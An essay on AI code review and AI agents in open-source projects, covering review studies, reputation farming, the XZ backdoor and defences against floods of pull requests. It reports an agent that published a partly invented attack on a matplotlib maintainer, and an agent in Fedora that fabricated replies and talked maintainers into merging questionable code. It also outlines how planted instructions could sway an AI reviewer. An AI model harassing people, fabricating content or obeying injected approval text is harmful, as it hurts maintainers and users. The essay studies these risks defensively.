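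They also looked at how quickly pull requests merged. They compared pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with all those it hadn't, whether from people or bots. At any given moment, an open pull request that Copilot had reviewed was 4% more likely to merge than that mixed group if it came from a person, and 21.5% less likely if it came from a bot. If bots' pull requests merge slowly whether or not Copilot reviews them, the second figure may have nothing to do with Copilot.

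Most of these bots were simple scripts for routine chores. Accounts run by AI agents opened only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the study mostly covers AI reviewing code from people and scripts.

When people review agents' code, they seem to have more to discuss. Zhong and colleagues studied 300 projects and found that these conversations were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. In one of them, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where that pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

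Developers have mixed views. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI review helped with both quality and speed. Of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% considered low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, including 26% who called them a major one. Meanwhile, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

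### Are AI reviewers lenient towards their own product?

None of these studies shows an AI reviewer being more lenient towards code from its own product. The closest evidence is Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's count of comments per pull request, in which three of four reviewers left more comments on their own product's pull requests than on others.

| Reviewer | Comments on other products' code | Comments on its own product's code |
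|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

The typical pull request received about the same number of comments either way, and a minority with very many comments raised the averages. Those pull requests may have been larger changes. More comments also don't make a review stricter, since ten remarks about style are easier on the author than one about a serious bug.

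Zhong and colleagues studied 928 conversations in which agents reviewed agents' code. These are slightly more informative, because in 94% of them the agent was reviewing code from its own product. In 31% of the conversations, the first comments led directly to a related change in the code, compared with 25% when agents reviewed human-written code. The reviews were evidently not empty praise, although agents may also be quicker than people to follow a reviewer's suggestions.

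AI reviewers may still be lenient toward code written by their own product, since some laboratory experiments have found that models prefer their own output. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing this with pull requests from known models, hiding who wrote them and changing superficial features such as variable names. If a reviewer becomes stricter when it can no longer recognise its own product's code, it was lenient before.

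Even a fair reviewer may miss more bugs in code written by its own model, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing how many a reviewer finds when it runs on the author's model with how many it finds when it runs on an unrelated one. Copilot can now approve pull requests, so they could also count how many planted bugs it would let into a project.

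## GitHub: deciding which accounts to trust

No reviewer, human or AI, catches every bug, so maintainers also consider who sent a change. They will usually review a pull request more quickly from an account whose last ten worked than from a stranger. If an account does enough good work, the project may give it write access, the right to change the official code directly.

GitHub makes much of this record public. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". Project pages show contributors' pictures, and profiles show a graph of daily contributions. Recruiters use these pages to find and screen candidates.

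A maintainer can see that another project merged an account's code, but not how carefully anyone read it, so trust can cascade from one project to another. Approvals within a project carry the same risk. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly just because a coding agent has approved them.

Some accounts fake this record. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes users who inflated their status by interacting with issues and pull requests that were already closed. AI has also made real contributions easier to make. As Neil explains, someone can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests to fix them, without using the software.

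A long record shows that an account can write acceptable code, but on its own it is weak evidence that whoever controls the account is honest. Suppose 1,000 people start contributing to projects, and one of them is an attacker who is willing to wait. If most of the honest ones lose interest and only 2% are still active two years later, about 20 remain, and the attacker is one of 21. The chance that a given active contributor is the attacker has risen from 0.1% to nearly 5%. Real attackers are surely much rarer than this, but patient ones would still make up a growing share of the contributors who remain as honest people leave.

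### XZ Utils

The best-known case of a manufactured reputation happened at XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. As far as anyone knows, it involved no AI agents. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on the project. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In spring 2022, several accounts with almost no other history online complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. By early 2023, Jia Tan could merge changes and was helping to run the project.

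In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March while investigating why remote logins were using so much processor time. By then the two versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux.

Each complaint on the mailing list looked like separate evidence that users wanted a new maintainer. If one operator wrote them all, they showed only what that operator wanted. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the accounts, so the coordination is inferred from the accounts' timing, their sparse histories and the fact that Jia Tan benefited.

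A Linux Foundation alert lists endorsements from unknown accounts and newcomers' requests to become maintainers as warning signs of such takeovers. Another sign is a pull request containing files that people can't read. The XZ backdoor was hidden in a supposed test file, so a reviewer who read only the source code would have missed it.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) points out that the malicious releases came from an account the project already trusted. The same was true of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages. Restrictions on newcomers would therefore not have stopped either attack, though stricter rules in 2021 might have made it harder for Jia Tan to get started.

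### Agents with a record

The XZ operation took more than two years and focused on one project. An AI agent could build a record in many projects at once. In February 2026, the security firm Socket reported that an account it identified as an AI agent was getting contributions merged across many projects. The account also emailed a maintainer to offer help, citing its merged work and describing itself as autonomous.

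That self-description is weak evidence about whether a human directs the agent. Somebody must have set the agent up, but its merged code doesn't show whether that person chose the projects or what they wanted. At this stage, someone improving a CV, someone advertising a service and a patient attacker would all leave much the same record.

An agent can also use a reputation that somebody else has earned. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to its mailing list about a contributor's account that seemed to be running an AI agent. The account kept assigning bugs to itself although it apparently had no power to resolve them. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, it also made up unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. It sent pull requests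 to several other projects, and maintainers accepted some of them.

Less than 90 minutes after the first message, Williamson told the mailing list that the account's owner had denied running the agent and said someone had compromised the account's credentials. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, and Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that developers reverted the Anaconda patches.

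If the owner's explanation is right, an unknown person directed or at least launched the agent. Either way, the agent changed what maintainers did, since they merged code after it argued for the change. It isn't clear whether the argument or the familiar account convinced them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The other incident of February 2026 began when Scott Shambaugh closed a pull request from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He described what happened on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The pull request was meant to make the library faster, but he closed it because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand the code.

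Shambaugh gave another reason in a later post. The agent had picked a task that matplotlib had set aside for beginners. Writing up the task and measuring the likely gain had taken him longer than making the change himself would have, but he did it so that a new contributor could learn from the task. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it anyway.

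The agent researched Shambaugh's contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent invented some of the details. It linked to the post in a comment on the pull request and later published an apology. The post didn't get the code merged, but it persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post without his account or the full discussion. He didn't collect those comments systematically, so the figure is only an impression.

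Several pieces of evidence suggest the agent acted without direct orders. Shambaugh found that it was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence of automation, but a person could have sent the agent a single instruction during those eight hours.

The operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment", told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and asked it to blog about its work. When it reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests they left out a "not".

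The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit this file. The operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Other agents' posts might therefore have influenced its personality. The file's history could show whether they did, but nobody has published it.

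Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. That ranking seems reasonable, but the exact numbers are one person's judgement, and much of the evidence comes from an operator who had reason to play down their part. Even if the first explanation is right, a person had told the agent to handle disagreements by itself and left it running for six days after the attack.

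### Swaying an AI reviewer

The matplotlib agent tried to pressure a human reviewer. An AI reviewer may be easier to influence, because the contributor writes most of what it reads, including the code, code comments and the description of the change. The contributor can describe a risky change as routine. They can also plant instructions to approve it (prompt injection).

False arguments in a tool's output almost always misled Kumarappan and Mujoo's small model. Many AI reviewers also receive pull requests as tool output. A reviewer with time to reason and run the code may be much harder to mislead.

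A short warning about unreliable information helped in Becker and colleagues' debates, but the protective prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested also made models less willing to accept correct advice. An agent reviewing code with such a prompt might ignore a contributor's valid explanation of why an odd-looking line is safe.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 human developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A contributor might therefore be more likely to get an incorrect change accepted by making it hard to follow than by disguising who wrote it.

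Planted text may already have affected models that tried to read about the matplotlib case. Shambaugh noticed that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research it, and he blamed their safety filters. Commenters on his blog attributed it instead to the agent's GitHub pages, which people had filled with attempted prompt injections and a string known to make Claude refuse to continue. Nobody tested this, but it suggests that a stranger might be able to stop an AI reviewer from working even without getting its approval.

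Researchers could measure the effect of wording by giving an AI reviewer the same faulty change with a neutral description, a reassuring one and none at all. If the reviewer catches the fault less often with the reassuring description than with the neutral one, the wording has affected its review. A project could guard against this by having the AI assess the code before it sees the description. The AI would still read any text planted in the code itself, and deleting all comments would also delete honest explanations. Limiting the reviewer's permissions is safer, because a reviewer without permission to merge can't merge anything, whatever it reads.

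### When a second AI reviewer helps

A project could also ask another AI to check the first one's work. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious bugs. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bug only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as copies of one model might, the figure is

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

At a correlation of 0.9 it is 18.4%, so the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first one missed.

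Using a model from another company may reduce this correlation, but it doesn't remove every shared cause of error. Both reviewers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading description. The second reviewer is also less independent if it sees the first one's approval before reaching its own verdict, since language models tend to defer to their peers.

A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence. One agent could read the code while another tries to reproduce the original bug and confirms that the change fixes it. A failed test counts against the change, however persuasive its description is. An extra check can also block more good changes. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, and any objection blocks a merge, two independent reviewers will block 19% of them.

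### Limits on open pull requests

Adding reviewers, human or AI, doesn't stop new pull requests from arriving. Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. Lamb, who helps maintain the project, describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours. If each took half an hour to review, a maintainer would need six hours to get through them.

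DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose which changes matter most. The project also declines pull requests from agents without meaningful human oversight, and closes others sooner when the author doesn't answer comments or pastes in unedited AI replies.

Automated tests had also become a bottleneck, taking more than seven hours to start on some days. DataFusion now runs them in contributors' own copies of the project, using the contributors' GitHub capacity, and its own wait has fallen to minutes.

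The limit on pull requests has not cleared the backlog, which was still growing when Lamb wrote on 1 December. The cap applies to each account, so the total can still rise as more accounts contribute. For example, 170 contributors with three open pull requests each would have 510 open in total. The cap also does little against one person with many accounts.

### Refusing outside changes

Other projects have stopped accepting code from strangers. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, refuses outside pull requests. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes them and turns them into bug reports or discussions. Outsiders can still contribute ideas, but the maintainers or their own agents write the code.

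Vercel, a web software company, uses a team of agents on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. One agent reproduces a bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. Vercel says that within four weeks this system was writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70% to 80% of issues. These figures don't show how many of the closed issues the agents had fixed.

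Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says the team comes to trust a particular agent and prompt after seeing them fix a certain kind of bug many times. This trust is still based on a record, but the maintainers know far more about their own agent than about a stranger's. They chose its instructions, can inspect its work and can rerun it after changing one thing. But if they use the same model to write and review the code, they may lose some of the variety that outside contributors bring.

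Agents for Astro, a framework for building websites, ask the person who reported a bug to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. That person has the failing program, so their answer provides evidence that another AI wouldn't get from reading the code.

GitHub has built some of these restrictions into the site. According to Chiang, maintainers can now reserve pull requests for people they have added to a project. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that since 28 October maintainers can also exempt an account from pull request limits if it is old enough or has enough merged work in the project.

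### 1,786 pull requests flagged as slop

Maintainers call low-quality AI-generated contributions "AI slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level until the data ended in July.

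Projects closed 97.9% of the flagged pull requests without merging them, typically within about six and a half hours, and merged only 11. This doesn't prove that the closed ones were bad, because mostly the same people flagged and closed them, and nobody checked the code independently. The maintainers may also have mistaken some beginners' work for AI output, though only 4.1% of authors protested. Authors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests.

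Raskin and colleagues then sorted the reasons that maintainers and bots gave for flagging or closing a pull request. The most common were:

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| The change made no sense | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| The change had no value | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
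| The author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |

Only about a quarter of the pull requests (439) received no reason, although Raskin and colleagues write that most received none. The 439 figure depends heavily on two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, which supplied 42% of the pull requests and 339 of the unexplained cases.

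Maintainers cited the contributor's profile as a reason in only about 5% of cases. Most of the other stated reasons concerned the change or the project's rules. Maintainers may have considered the profile more often without saying so, especially when they gave no reason. In huggingface/transformers, a bot checks for signs such as a new account or one that has copied an unusually large number of projects within 24 hours.

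### What newcomers lose

Judging contributions by their sender can shut out honest beginners, because they need merged work to earn a maintainer's attention and need that attention to get work merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 294 projects which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Part of that difference could reflect worse code, so it doesn't measure unfair rejection.

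In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) acknowledges the problem but gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the projects needed more people writing code and helping beginners learn was an investment in the community. But a one-sentence prompt can now produce more code than a maintainer can review, and regular contributors were waiting weeks for answers while Lamb dealt with strangers' AI output.

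This is a strong reply as far as maintainers' time is concerned, because reviewing a contribution takes more work than submitting one, and a volunteer who reads everything will have less time for the people most likely to keep the project going. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey. But the reply doesn't show that account age is a good way to choose. An account may be new because it is a student's first, and a spammer can buy an old account or wait a year before using a new one.

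Projects can also judge newcomers by what they do during the review. Practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* put more weight on visible participation in the current review than on a contributor's profile. They wanted a change limited in size, evidence that someone had tested it, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it later. A beginner can meet these conditions, but agents can appear to meet some of them too, and reviewers still need time to check the answers.

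OpenClaw's maintainers have made it easier for beginners to contribute. GitHub reports that they looked for promising ideas in imperfect pull requests and helped contributors finish the changes. Many of the first-time contributions they merged came from people who weren't developers and had used an agent to fix a specific problem. This approach requires maintainers to have enough time to help, and in many projects they no longer do.

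Lamb's order of priority is also a poor defence against a patient attacker. By 2023, Jia Tan had an account more than a year old, a history of useful work and apparent support from other accounts. A project that wants to catch such an attacker has to keep checking code from contributors it already trusts. Lamb now goes through approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes when something is unclear. In one case, the tests and code shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191, and a person could easily see what the change did.
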